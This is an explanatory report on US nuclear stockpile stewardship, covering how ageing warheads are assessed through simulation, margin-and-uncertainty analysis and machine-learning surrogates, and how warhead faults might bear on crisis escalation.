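# AI-assisted simulation of weaknesses in the nuclear stockpile, and the risk of escalation

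## What is a weakness in the nuclear stockpile, and how could it matter for war?

A state's nuclear stockpile is all the warheads it keeps, whether deployed on missiles and at bomber bases or stored in reserve. A weakness is a fault in a warhead, from ageing, manufacture or design, that could make the warhead less safe, meaning more likely to explode by accident, or less reliable, meaning less likely to explode as intended if a leader orders its use. The United States last exploded a nuclear warhead in 1992, and since then its scientists have looked for weaknesses by taking sample warheads apart, running laboratory experiments and simulating warheads on supercomputers. Machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns patterns from examples, now helps with all of this work. AI is also moving closer to nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, networks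 and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the US Department of Energy, is responsible for American warheads and the three laboratories that design and assess them: Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The armed forces hold the finished weapons and operate the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry them. Most public evidence on the subject comes from the United States, which discloses more about its warheads than any other nuclear-armed state.

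### The parts of a warhead and how they age

In a modern US warhead, chemical high explosive squeezes a plutonium core, called the pit, until the plutonium sustains a chain reaction. The energy from this first stage sets off a second stage, which supplies most of the explosive power. The many remaining parts include batteries, cables, fuzes, safety switches, seals and structural parts. NNSA's administrator, Williams (2026), told Congress in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* that non-nuclear components are the "overwhelming majority" of a weapon.

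Some parts wear out on a known schedule. Warheads contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that strengthens the first-stage reaction. Tritium has a half-life of about 12.3 years, so a fresh filling loses roughly a quarter of its tritium in five years. NNSA must therefore keep making it, and Williams reported that annual production rose from 223 grams in 2007 to 3,300 grams in 2025. Power sources and neutron generators also have short lives. Technicians replace all of these at set intervals, and NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) describes their ageing as predictable and well understood.

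Other parts deteriorate on no fixed schedule. High explosive can change chemically over decades. Plastics and rubber stiffen or give off gases that corrode nearby metal, and electronic components fail. Plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages the metal's structure, and researchers are still studying how much that matters. Some faults have nothing to do with age, such as a bad batch of material or a design error that nobody noticed when the weapon entered service.

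If a part has degraded in one warhead, the same part may be degrading in hundreds of others, because warheads of one type share a design, materials, suppliers and often a period of manufacture. The United States has only two types of warhead for its land-based long-range missiles and two for its submarine missiles, so a fault common to one type would affect a large share of the force.

### How many warheads, and how old

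The US stockpile held 3,748 warheads in September 2023, according to the last official count. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it held about 3,700 as of February 2026. These researchers work at the Federation of American Scientists, a non-governmental group whose estimate for 2023 was only 40 warheads below the official figure. They estimate that about 1,770 warheads are deployed and 1,930 are in storage as a "hedge" against technical or geopolitical surprises. The stockpile does not include about 1,342 more warheads that are retired and waiting to be dismantled.

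No official table of warhead ages is public. NNSA wrote in 2024 that the average age "remains high" and that many weapons are past the life their designers expected. The W78, a warhead for land-based missiles, entered the stockpile in 1979, and its replacement is not due until the early 2030s. Age is also hard to define because refurbished weapons mix old parts with new. Production of the B61-12 bomb began in 2021, but its nuclear components are modified versions of those in a much older bomb.

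The stockpile is shifting from old parts towards new ones. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reports seven warhead modernisation programmes running at once and a request of $27.4 billion for weapons work. Williams told Congress that NNSA would no longer define itself "solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would concentrate on production. New parts remove some ageing problems but add a risk of manufacturing faults, and they have never been tested in a nuclear explosion. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which campaigns against the programme, argues in *Trump Accelerates New Nuclear Warhead Production* (2026) that newly made pits could erode confidence in the stockpile because the United States cannot test them. NNSA responds that the new warheads will draw on nuclear designs that the United States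 tested before 1992.

### From explosive tests to stockpile stewardship

During the Cold War, the United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, mainly to develop new designs. Testing also gave the laboratories a direct way to resolve doubts about a warhead. Congress imposed a temporary moratorium on testing in 1992, President Clinton extended it, and in 1996 he signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. The Senate has never ratified the treaty.

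The halt in nuclear testing left the laboratories with ageing weapons that they could no longer check by exploding them. In 1993 Congress told the Department of Energy to set up a programme of stockpile stewardship, the maintenance and assessment of warheads without nuclear explosions. The programme's current legal basis is *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters*, a chapter of the U.S. Code that requires it to support advanced computing, experiments with high-energy lasers, and hydrotests, in which explosives put a mock-up under so much pressure that its metal flows like a liquid. Many of the facilities that do this work are now decades old, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

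The same chapter bars underground tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test", in which case the prohibition lifts. India and Pakistan both tested in 1998. On a plain reading, the legal bar ended that year, and presidential policy has kept the United States from testing since.

### The yearly cycle

Stewardship follows a yearly cycle that begins with surveillance, the regular withdrawal, inspection and testing of sample warheads and parts. Technicians take weapons from the production line or military custody and disassemble them step by step to spot anything abnormal and preserve the parts for study. They rebuild some as flight-test units, replacing the nuclear materials with harmless substitutes and adding instruments that radio back data. The Air Force and Navy fly these units on real missiles and aircraft. Laboratories test other parts, sometimes destroying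 them.

Inspecting a small sample of warheads each year can miss a rare fault for years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of the warheads of one type have a certain fault and that inspectors open ten a year. The chance that a year's sample contains at least one faulty warhead is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. After five years and fifty warheads, it is still only about 64 per cent, even if inspectors never overlook the fault. If the fault is worsening in the meantime, it may no longer be rare when inspectors first find it. Better prediction would have to reveal such faults before sampling does.

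When surveillance or the military finds an anomaly, specialists decide whether it could affect safety, security, reliability or performance. If it might, they open a significant finding investigation. Investigators may review historical data, run new experiments on the material, repeat a major test or simulate the consequences. NNSA notes that a case can stay open through several annual cycles. Investigators close it once they have judged the effect on the weapon and decided what, if anything, to do about it. Many anomalies turn out to be harmless. Whether one matters depends on how far the warhead's expected performance is above the point of failure, and on how well specialists know that margin.

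Each year, the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, the military headquarters for nuclear forces, must each assess the weapon types for which they are responsible. Each laboratory appoints a red team, with experts from the other two, to challenge its conclusions. The U.S. Code requires the directors and the commander to submit their reports by 1 December. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy forward the reports unaltered to the President by 1 February, and the President sends them to Congress by 15 March.

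Every report must include a judgment on whether an underground nuclear test is necessary to resolve any problem the assessment has identified. An official who judges a test necessary must name the specific test and explain why no alternative would work. In the 28th assessment cycle, which ended in fiscal year 2024, the laboratory directors judged the stockpile safe, secure and effective and saw no need for a test. They could have reached this conclusion while knowing of problems that they believed they could handle by other means. The reports are classified, so outsiders see the conclusion but not the evidence behind it.

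### Simulation codes and machine learning

The assessment relies heavily on simulation codes, which are programs that compute a physical process from equations and measured material properties. To study an ageing rubber seal, for instance, a code might use equations for how gas seeps through rubber and how rubber deforms under load, along with laboratory measurements of that particular rubber, to calculate the state of the seal month by month.

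A machine-learning model starts from examples instead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a laboratory has measured the stiffness of 5,000 seals between 5 and 30 years old. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. During training, a computer feeds in what is known about each seal, such as its age, batch and storage temperature, compares the model's output with the measured stiffness, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model can predict the stiffness of a seal that was not among the examples. Each prediction takes a fraction of a second, and nobody has to describe the chemistry of rubber to the computer.

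A machine-learning model is weak on cases unlike its training examples. It will still return a number for a 45-year-old seal, even though it has learned nothing about seals of that age. A simulation code can also be wrong at that age if its equations leave out a chemical process that starts late. But a physicist can read the equations and ask whether they still hold at 45 years, which is much harder to do with a model's thousands or millions of fitted numbers.

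Stockpile work produces a growing supply of inspection images, component measurements and sensor records, but data from nuclear explosions is scarce. The US stopped exploding complete warheads in 1992, and none of those tests involved a warhead with forty-year-old parts. Developers can make up for part of the shortage by running a slow simulation code many times and training a model on its output. This surrogate model imitates the code quickly, but it also reproduces any errors in the code. NNSA intends to go further in this direction. Williams told Congress that it would bring El Capitan, its most powerful supercomputer, to the Genesis Mission, a government effort to join AI with advanced computing.

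### Other states that do not test

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates 2026 military stockpiles of 4,400 warheads for Russia, 620 for China, 290 for France, 225 for Britain, 190 for India, 170 for Pakistan, 90 for Israel and 60 for North Korea. Only North Korea has openly tested nuclear weapons this century, six times in all. The US State Department alleges that China has carried out very small explosions and muffled their seismic signal.

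All of these states face a version of the American problem, but with very different resources. Britain shares work on prediction with the United States under a mutual defence agreement. India and Pakistan each stopped after a handful of nuclear tests, so they have far less data from explosions to check simulations against. Most of these states keep secret what they do about ageing warheads.

### From a faulty warhead to a dangerous crisis

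"Vulnerability" can mean either a fault inside a warhead or exposure to enemy attack, as when a missile could destroy a silo or an intruder could break into a communications network. Either can exist without the other. For example, a defective warhead may be aboard a submarine that no enemy can find. This report calls the fault a "weakness" and the exposure "vulnerability to attack". Engineers may say that a fault "escalates" when it grows from a nuisance into a failure, but strategists use the word for a crisis or war that moves towards nuclear use. This report uses "escalate" only for conflicts and says that a fault spreads or worsens.

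A weakness could still affect the risk of escalation, because deterrence depends on what leaders believe about nuclear weapons. If a president learned during a confrontation that one type of warhead might not work, the natural remedy would be to ready other types or load reserve warheads onto missiles. An adversary who saw the loading could not easily tell whether it was meant to compensate for a fault or prepare for war. Telling the difference has become harder since February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian deployed warheads, expired. Kristensen and colleagues point out that both countries could now load several hundred stored warheads, and that without the treaty's inspections and data exchanges each will know less about the other's forces.

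The adversary might also learn of the fault and take a risk it would otherwise avoid. A safety fault could cause an accident that someone mistakes for an attack. Over a longer period, doubt about warheads could bring back explosive testing. The experts Losey (2025) interviewed for Defense News agreed that other states would follow if the United States returned to full tests.

These are arguments about how people would behave. The public record holds no crisis that began with a warhead fault, and the American system has buffers against one. The reserve exists partly for technical surprises, and if an assessment finds a deficiency, the law requires the commander of Strategic Command to discuss which other weapons or measures could do the same job. Faults usually develop over years and can take several more to investigate, whereas a crisis may last only days, and the most direct of these dangers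 would arise only if the two coincided. Finding a fault early makes that less likely, because engineers can then repair it in peacetime and without hurry. A false alarm during a confrontation would have the opposite effect, and leaders would have little time to find out that it was false.

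## How is a warhead judged without a nuclear explosion?

The weapons laboratories judge a warhead by calculating how it would perform and how far that performance is above the point of failure, a distance called the margin. Scientists measure how the warhead's materials behave and feed the results into a simulation code. They check the code's output against records of old underground tests and new laboratory experiments, then compare the margin with the possible error in it. A mistake at any step affects the final judgment.

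### From measured materials to a simulated warhead

A simulation code divides a warhead into many small cells and time into very short steps. At each step it uses the conservation of mass, momentum and energy to calculate what moves from each cell to its neighbours. Those laws are the same for every substance, so the code also needs data on the material in each cell. These data include the equation of state, which gives a material's pressure at each density and temperature, as well as how strongly a metal resists deformation and how readily its atomic nuclei absorb or scatter neutrons.

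Laboratories get these data from experiments and quantum-mechanical calculations. Plutonium is especially difficult because it changes crystal structure several times as it warms towards its melting point, and the 94 electrons in each atom interact in ways that are hard to compute. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), a study of NNSA's computing needs by a body that advises the US government on science, found that designers still lack a fully satisfactory model of metal strength that is efficient enough for everyday design work.

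Precision matters because a warhead amplifies energy in stages, and each stage creates the conditions for the next. A small error in calculating an early stage can therefore grow into a large error in the predicted yield, the total energy of the explosion.

### Why simple theory fails for high explosives

The 2023 study uses high explosives to illustrate the difficulty, because much of the research on these explosives is unclassified. In a detonation, a shock wave compresses and heats the explosive, which reacts and releases the energy that drives the shock onward at 8 to 10 kilometres a second.

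The simplest description, Chapman–Jouguet theory, assumes that the explosive reacts completely and instantly in an infinitely thin front. An analyst who has measured the speed of the front can calculate the pressure and density behind it from the conservation laws alone. The calculation takes very little computation, and for gases it is often right to within 1 or 2 per cent. But later experiments showed that some of its results, including the pressure, were off by 10 to 15 per cent. That error is acceptable in mining but too large for a warhead, where the explosive has to squeeze the pit with very tight timing.

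Zeldovich, von Neumann and Döring independently improved the theory by giving the reaction a finite speed, so that pressure and density change gradually behind the shock. Better computers then let researchers add heat flow, friction within the fluid and curved fronts, and each addition exposed flaws in the simpler theories. In gases, experiments showed that secondary shocks run sideways across the front and that the flow behind it swirls in three dimensions.

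Warheads use solid explosives, which are even harder to simulate. These are crystals held together by a plastic binder, and they are opaque, so experimenters cannot easily see inside the detonation. The zone in which the explosive reacts is only tens of micrometres thick, about one ten-thousandth of the size of the assembly around it. Simulating the whole assembly with cells as wide as that zone would require about 10,000 cells in each direction, or a trillion in all, and resolving the chemistry would require even smaller cells. One pioneering simulation of just one cubic millimetre of explosive needed about a billion cells, and it still did not accurately model friction or how the crystals deform.

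The laboratories use simplified engineering models of the explosive and fit the models' adjustable numbers to experiments and detailed simulations of small samples. They also test each manufactured batch extensively. The National Academies concluded that truly predictive simulation of high explosives is not feasible even on an exascale computer, which performs at least a billion billion calculations a second. They described the situation for the later stages of a warhead as "quite similar".

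### Calibration on old tests

Calibration means adjusting a model's uncertain inputs until its output matches measurements. Designers used it to make their codes useful when they could still explode warheads, and today's codes still depend on it. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a 2009 review that Congress requested, describes four adjustable parameters, or "knobs", that stood in for physics the laboratories did not understand in detail. Code users set the knobs to match important features of underground tests. The reviewers said the four knobs together represented the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion.

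According to the 2023 study, methods calibrated in this way are "not predictive outside the range of the data in which they were calibrated". Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer predicts a car's stopping distance from its speed with the formula d = kv², and chooses k to fit a measurement at 50 km/h. The formula leaves out the distance the car covers while the driver reacts, which grows with v, not v². If the true distance in metres is 0.2v + 0.006v², the fitted value of k is 0.01, and the formula is right to within 10 per cent between 40 and 60 km/h. At 120 km/h it gives 144 metres, but the true distance is about 110. Fitting k made up for the missing reaction distance only near 50 km/h.

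How far a simulation code can be trusted depends on how closely a warhead matches the tested ones in age and manufacture as well as design. A code fitted to tests of young warheads may be wrong about old ones. The laboratories try to keep refurbished warheads as close as possible to the originals, but suppliers no longer make some of the materials, factories have changed their methods, and the remaining original parts keep ageing. The effects of small departures from a tested design are fairly safe to calculate, but larger departures require a code that relies more on physics and less on fitted numbers.

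The old tests also provide less evidence than their number suggests. In *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) reviewed the laboratories' methods for JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. They found that the United States' thousand or so underground tests often gave little coverage of any one function in any one type of weapon. The instruments mostly recorded overall results such as yield, so the test record might not reveal that a code matched a yield only because two of its errors cancelled out. The reviewers added that the record would remain too small for confident statistics even if testing resumed.

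### Validation with new experiments

If an analyst has adjusted a code to match a test, its agreement with that test is weak evidence that the code is right. Validation means checking the code against measurements that nobody used to build or adjust it. New measurements come from hydrotests, from high-energy lasers that briefly create extreme temperatures and pressures, and from subcritical experiments, which use plutonium but produce no self-sustaining chain reaction. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reported that its indoor firing facility had carried out 200 explosive experiments. In spring 2025, the laboratory's teams fired two major hydrotests for the W87-1, which will be the first modern US warhead made entirely of new parts.

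Each of these experiments covers only part of what happens in a warhead. When a simulation disagrees with an experiment, the cause may be a wrong equation, cells that are too large, a programming mistake or a faulty measurement. The 2009 reviewers found that the laboratories did not estimate several of these errors separately, so an analyst could mistake a computational error for an error in the physics equations.

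A code that has matched every experiment so far may still fail on the next problem. The reviewers knew of no clear way to measure how close a new problem is to the old ones, so specialists have to judge that from experience. This matters for the W87-1, which Livermore intends to certify without a nuclear explosion. In the summary of the 2009 review, the National Research Council accepted that a new warhead could in principle be certified this way if its design was "close" enough to tested ones, but asked the laboratories to find ways to quantify closeness.

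### Margin against uncertainty

The laboratories combine the evidence using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. They treat the warhead's operation as a sequence of steps, each of which must deliver enough to start the next. Eardley and colleagues compare such a step to ignition in a petrol engine. The fuel does not burn if the spark is too weak, but once it ignites, it releases almost the same energy however strong the spark was. Engineers call the sudden drop from success to failure a cliff, and they want each step to operate well away from its edge.

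The margin, M, is the best estimate of performance at the low end of its normal range, minus the best estimate of the minimum needed. The uncertainty, U, combines how far the real performance might fall below its estimate and how far the real minimum might be above its estimate. The confidence ratio is M divided by U. When M/U is above 1, the lowest credible performance exceeds the highest credible minimum.

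Here is an example with invented numbers. A part delivers 1.5 units of energy and the next stage needs 1.0, so the margin is 0.5. The delivered energy could be 0.12 lower than estimated and the requirement 0.08 higher, so the uncertainty is 0.2 and the ratio is 2.5. Now suppose that ageing reduces the margin by 0.01 a year. The uncertainty grows by 0.005 a year, because the part is moving further from the conditions in which anyone tested it. After t years:

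M/U = (0.5 − 0.01t) / (0.2 + 0.005t)

| Years from now | Margin | Uncertainty | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.250 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 0.35 | 0.275 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 1.0 |

The ratio reaches 1 after 20 years. The best estimate still puts the part 0.3 above the minimum, but the laboratory can no longer rule out failure. If new experiments kept the uncertainty at 0.2, the ratio would not reach 1 until year 30, even though the part would age in the same way. If the margin were really shrinking by 0.02 a year, the ratio would reach 1 after 12 years. Such a forecast can give engineers many years to plan a repair, but the date depends heavily on rates they may know poorly.

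In practice, the laboratories want a ratio well above 1, because U is an estimate and may leave something out. In this example, requiring a ratio of at least 2 would mean acting after only five years.

The ratio also depends on how U is defined. In 2009 the laboratories had not agreed whether U meant one or two standard deviations (a common measure of spread). Doubling U would turn a ratio of 2.5 into 1.25. Eardley and colleagues subtract U from the margin before dividing, which gives 1.5 for the same part. The ratio is therefore most useful for following one part over time. Eardley and colleagues advised caution in comparing it between weapon systems, because every system is different.

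A single ratio can also hide how failures would be distributed. The 2009 reviewers illustrated this with two hypothetical cases. In the first, manufacturing varies from one device to the next, and 90 per cent of the devices will work. In the second, the devices are practically identical, but scientists are unsure about a property of the material, so there is a 90 per cent chance that all of them will work and otherwise none will. Using two devices raises the chance of at least one success to 99 per cent in the first case but leaves it at 90 per cent in the second. The second case is much more worrying for a nuclear force, because holding more warheads of the same type would give no protection.

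### What outside reviewers have concluded

Eardley and colleagues judged the method "highly promising" but unfinished. In briefings on several weapon systems, they heard that most known failure modes had ratios between 2 and 10. One part of one system had an unsatisfactory ratio, and the laboratories had responded with a design change that would raise it while slightly reducing margin elsewhere. The reviewers counted this as a success because the method had shown where work was needed. They also noted that the method could not address failure modes nobody had thought of, and urged the laboratories to set up a formal process for finding them all.

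As a rough check on the experts, the same reviewers guessed from informal conversations, not test records, that about 24 of nearly 1,200 US nuclear tests (2 per cent) had surprised the people who planned them. They thought this probably overstated the risk for stockpile weapons, which designers had studied more carefully than earlier ones. But the figure measures how well experts predicted tests of new devices. Their successors have to predict how decades-old warheads will behave, and cannot check their predictions with a nuclear test.

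By 2009 the National Research Council was calling the method "sound and valuable", but it also found that the list of critical steps was incomplete and that the laboratories had not documented the method well enough and made only limited use of it in the annual assessment. The reviewers insisted that the method could not become a "black box of mathematical formulas", since experienced designers have to decide which uncertainties to include and how large they are. That is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on the designers' judgment, and fewer and fewer of them have ever worked on a nuclear test.

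The 2023 study reported that all recent assessments had found that the current stockpile's confidence ratios were high. But it also said that the laboratories do not fully know where their models stop being accurate, and the cliffs lie partly in the regions where accuracy is uncertain. The ratios are classified, so outsiders have to rely on reviewers with security clearances.

Plutonium ageing is a good test of the method because the evidence has changed. The 2023 study reported that radiation damage had apparently caused no measurable change in the metal's properties over decades. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reports that researchers have observed some effects since 2010 and that the properties are changing gradually, though not enough to cast doubt on current performance. The laboratories plan to recalculate margins and uncertainties as a function of pit age for every weapon system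 by fiscal year 2030. JASON supports the plan but warns that some statistical analyses, especially of old data from tests designed for other purposes, are "multivariate, difficult, and risky". It wants outside experts to review these analyses rigorously before they are used for major decisions.

### What El Capitan has changed

Estimating margins and uncertainties takes many simulations, because analysts have to vary the uncertain inputs to see how the result changes. Trying every combination of ten inputs with three values each would take 3¹⁰, or 59,049, simulations. Early designers could not run that many. They modeled warheads in one or two dimensions by assuming they were symmetrical, although real warheads have three-dimensional features that affect how they work. The first full three-dimensional simulations of a nuclear weapon explosion came decades later, and one of them ran for nearly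 3,000 hours, or about four months, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2002).

El Capitan, the supercomputer at Livermore that all three weapons laboratories share, can run 3,000 three-dimensional problems a day at standard resolution or 170 at high resolution. Running all 59,049 combinations would take about 20 days at standard resolution and almost a year at high resolution, even if the machine did nothing else. Analysts therefore run a sample and increasingly train surrogate models to estimate the rest. Brad Wallin, who runs Livermore's weapons programme, told SIGNAL Media in *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization* that El Capitan is "about a factor of 20 faster" than the laboratory's previous machine.

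Livermore moved El Capitan to its classified network at the end of March 2025, and designers soon began using it for the annual assessment. NNSA's *Quarterly Highlights* (2025) reports that they completed sets of three-dimensional simulations at medium resolution and several highly detailed ones, fast enough to inform that year's findings. Livermore finished the assessment in fiscal year 2025, after it and Los Alamos had reviewed each other's weapons. Whether the new simulations changed any conclusion is not public.

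With more computing power, simulations can use smaller cells, which make the arithmetic more accurate, and laboratories can do more runs, which show more clearly how sensitive a simulated warhead is to its inputs. But a faster computer cannot supply a missing measurement or correct a wrong equation. Memory is also a constraint. The 2023 study estimated that the most detailed simulations the laboratories want would need 5 to 10 petabytes, and El Capitan has 5.43. El Capitan was the world's fastest computer until a Chinese machine overtook it in June 2026, and it was still second in November, as Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported.

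### A fault that simulation revealed

In 2011, the Washington Post described the best-known public example of a simulation that uncovered a serious weakness, from work done at Livermore several years earlier. According to Popular Science's summary of the story, *Advanced Supercomputer Models Supplant Real-World Nuclear Weapons Tests*, scientists had modelled a weapon from leaving storage to reaching its target. They found flaws that would cause the warhead to "fail catastrophically", in the words of Bruce Goodwin, who led the laboratory's weapons programmes. The military had fixed the problem by the time the story appeared.

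The fault concerned the weapon's ballistics, not its nuclear explosion, so an underground test could not have revealed it. One of the surveillance programme's flight tests might have exposed it under the right conditions, so the Post's claim, as reported by Popular Science, that no physical test could have done so goes too far. But flight tests are expensive and infrequent, and a simulation can cover many more conditions. The press accounts do not explain how the laboratory confirmed the fault before the military acted on it.

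Jon Kyl, a Republican senator, said that simulation had taught the United States more about its weapons, but that the weapons had "bigger problems" than anyone had realised. He thought the country should keep its legal right to test. The Arms Control Association, which supports the test ban treaty, drew the opposite conclusion from the same Post article. Its *Science Replaces Nuclear Tests* (2011) argued that the Senate could now ratify the treaty with confidence because scientists understood the weapons better than they had in the testing era. The case supports part of each argument. Simulation found a serious fault in time for an orderly repair, in a weapon that had presumably passed its earlier assessments. But the fault affected the weapon's flight, which engineers can still test in full. Finding it is little evidence of how well the codes predict the nuclear explosion, which engineers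 cannot test in full.

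## Where does machine learning enter the simulation?

Machine learning can ease the weapons laboratories' shortage of computing time by imitating slow calculations. It can do less about their shortage of measurements, although it helps scientists extract more information from the experiments they run.

*Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023) is the founding document of NNSA's work in this field. Staff from the agency and its three laboratories wrote it after several years of exploratory projects. They proposed using AI throughout a warhead's life, from the discovery of materials to surveillance. They also explained that commercial methods would not be enough, because weapons scientists have little experimental data and their errors can have grave consequences. Until researchers had solved the problem of trust, Ahrens and colleagues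 wanted high-consequence decisions to rely only on AI whose solutions had been validated or whose work a human reviewed.

### Surrogates for whole simulations

A surrogate model takes the same inputs as a simulation, such as a part's dimensions and material properties, and returns a few chosen results, such as the peak pressure. It is fast because it skips the simulation's thousands of small time steps, but an analyst who doubts a result cannot look through those steps for the cause.

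Ahrens and colleagues wrote that surrogates had run up to 1,000 times faster than direct simulation, "with only limited degradation in accuracy". They did not name the simulations or say how much accuracy was lost, so the figure is best read as applying to favourable cases. The Department of Energy's undated page *AI* describes surrogates as "dramatically speeding up" stockpile simulations but gives no numbers.

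To build a surrogate, analysts first choose which simulations to run, usually spreading the inputs across the whole range of interest. They train the surrogate on most of the results and hold back the rest. They then compare its predictions with the held-back results to measure how accurate it is on inputs it was not trained on. If the errors are too large, they run the slow code on more inputs, chosen where the surrogate's predictions are least certain, and retrain it.

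Analysts can find those uncertain regions by training several surrogates on the same runs and looking for inputs where their answers disagree. They can also use kriging, a statistical method that estimates values between known points and gives an error range that widens with distance from them.

Diaw, McKerns and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Accurate Surrogates for Simulations of Complex Systems*, automated this cycle at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, another national laboratory. Their software stores every run of the slow model in a database and checks the surrogate's prediction against each new run. If the error exceeds a set limit, the software retrains the surrogate on all the stored runs. If that fails, it runs the slow model more times and tries again.

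The team compared two ways of choosing new runs. One spread them out at random, favouring sparsely sampled regions. The other used search programs to find the peaks, valleys and other turning points of the model's output. On standard mathematical test functions, random sampling reached an acceptable average error sooner. But on a function whose lowest point is in a long, narrow valley, random sampling reproduced the area around that point much less accurately than the search method did.

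The difference matters for a warhead because the cliffs in its performance may occupy a small part of the range of inputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory tests a surrogate on 1,000 held-back runs. The error is 0.1 per cent in 990 of them and 30 per cent in the ten nearest a cliff. The average error is only 0.4 per cent, but the surrogate is useless for estimating the margin. Analysts therefore have to look at the largest errors and where they occur, as well as the average.

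### How much computing a surrogate saves

Training a surrogate takes computer time, which reduces the overall gain in speed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that analysts want 100,000 runs of a code that takes 10 computer-hours per run, or 1,000,000 hours in total. A surrogate that is 1,000 times faster would produce 100,000 answers in 1,000 hours. But if training it requires 5,000 runs of the slow code, that adds 50,000 hours. The total is then 51,000 hours, so the overall gain is about 20-fold.

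If N is the number of answers wanted, n the number of training runs and s the surrogate's speed advantage, then:

gain = 1 / (n/N + 1/s)

In the example, n/N is 0.05 and 1/s is 0.001. The training runs account for nearly all the cost, and even an infinitely fast surrogate would raise the gain only to 20. Changing the number of training runs or answers has a much larger effect:

| Answers wanted | Training runs | Hours with the code alone | Hours with a surrogate | Gain |
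|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 50,050 | None |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 501,000 | 2-fold |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 51,000 | 20-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 10,000,000 | 60,000 | 167-fold |

These totals omit the held-back test runs and the time to train the network. Including them would lower the gains somewhat. A surrogate is worth building when analysts need a very large number of results, as they do when they vary many uncertain inputs to estimate a margin. If they need only a handful, they might as well run the simulation code itself.

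Ahrens and colleagues expected that a sufficiently accurate model might need tens of thousands to millions of training samples. If every sample were a full three-dimensional simulation, producing them would be difficult even on El Capitan. One remedy is to reuse what a surrogate has already learned when the design changes, so that each new design needs only a few new runs. Another is to train the surrogate to imitate a smaller part of the calculation.

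### Learned components inside a code

Developers can replace one part of a simulation with a learned model and leave the rest of the code alone. A natural candidate is a material's equation of state. Calculating it from quantum mechanics is far too slow to do in every cell at every step, so codes have long used tables or fitted formulas. A learned model does the same job and can draw on more of these quantum calculations.

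Training data is easier to get for a model that replaces one component of a simulation than for a surrogate that replaces the whole run. One run gives a whole-run surrogate a single example, but it may contain millions of cells and steps, each of which is an example for a component model. The surrounding code also still enforces the conservation laws, so mass is conserved even if a learned equation of state returns the wrong pressure.

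Diaw and colleagues tested their method on an equation of state for extremely dense nuclear matter, like that in neutron stars. Their surrogate calculated pressure from the density and the proportion of protons. The difficulty was a phase transition, a change in the form of matter, during which the pressure levels off for a while as the density increases. A smooth curve tends to round off the corners at either end of this plateau. The surrogate reproduced the plateau after 6,846 evaluations of the original model, a large number for a function of only two inputs. Metals such as plutonium also change phase, so material models for weapons work have similar corners.

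An error in a component can build up because the code uses the component's output to calculate the next step. In the simplest case, a component that makes a quantity 0.1 per cent too large at every step would bring it to about 2.7 times its correct value after 1,000 steps. Real errors often partly cancel or die away, but a developer cannot assume that they will, so a component that scores well on isolated examples still has to pass tests inside the running code.

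Other learned components help keep a simulation running. Many codes use a mesh of cells that moves with the material. When the material swirls, the cells can twist until they turn inside out and the calculation stops. Designers prevent this by "relaxing" the mesh (moving it independently of the material), but too much relaxation blurs physical details in the results. They have traditionally found the right settings by trial and error, restarting the simulation each time it failed.

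In a project called Vidya, which began in 2019, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trained a neural network, a machine-learning model made of many layers of simple calculations, to take over this task. The network takes in the changing shape of the mesh, and its output determines where and when to relax it. It improves over repeated simulations, much as a designer would. Relaxing the mesh too much is more dangerous than letting it tangle, because the designer will notice a tangled mesh, but a simulation with too much relaxation finishes normally and gives a slightly wrong answer. To detect the error, someone has to compare the result with a more carefully tuned run or an experiment.

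### Networks constrained by physical laws

An ordinary neural network has no built-in knowledge of physics. If a few examples are all it has, it may fit them closely and still predict that energy appears from nowhere. Researchers can discourage such answers by adding a penalty during training:

total error = error on the examples + λ × violation of the equations

The number λ sets how heavily a violation counts. Suppose a network predicts the temperature along a cooling metal rod. The heat equation relates how fast the temperature changes at each point to how sharply the temperature profile curves there. The computer can calculate both quantities from the network's output and penalise any departure from the equation, even at places and times where nobody has measured the temperature. The equation therefore supplies information that the measurements lack.

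Livermore was using constraints of this kind by 2018. In *Deep learning for physics*, Spears described training networks on fusion simulations with penalties that forced the output to satisfy physical principles, then improving the networks with experimental data. The 2023 strategy made physics-informed learning one of its three areas for basic research. Ahrens and colleagues hoped it would produce models of whole weapon systems that could forecast the effects of ageing once analysts had calibrated them to surveillance data.

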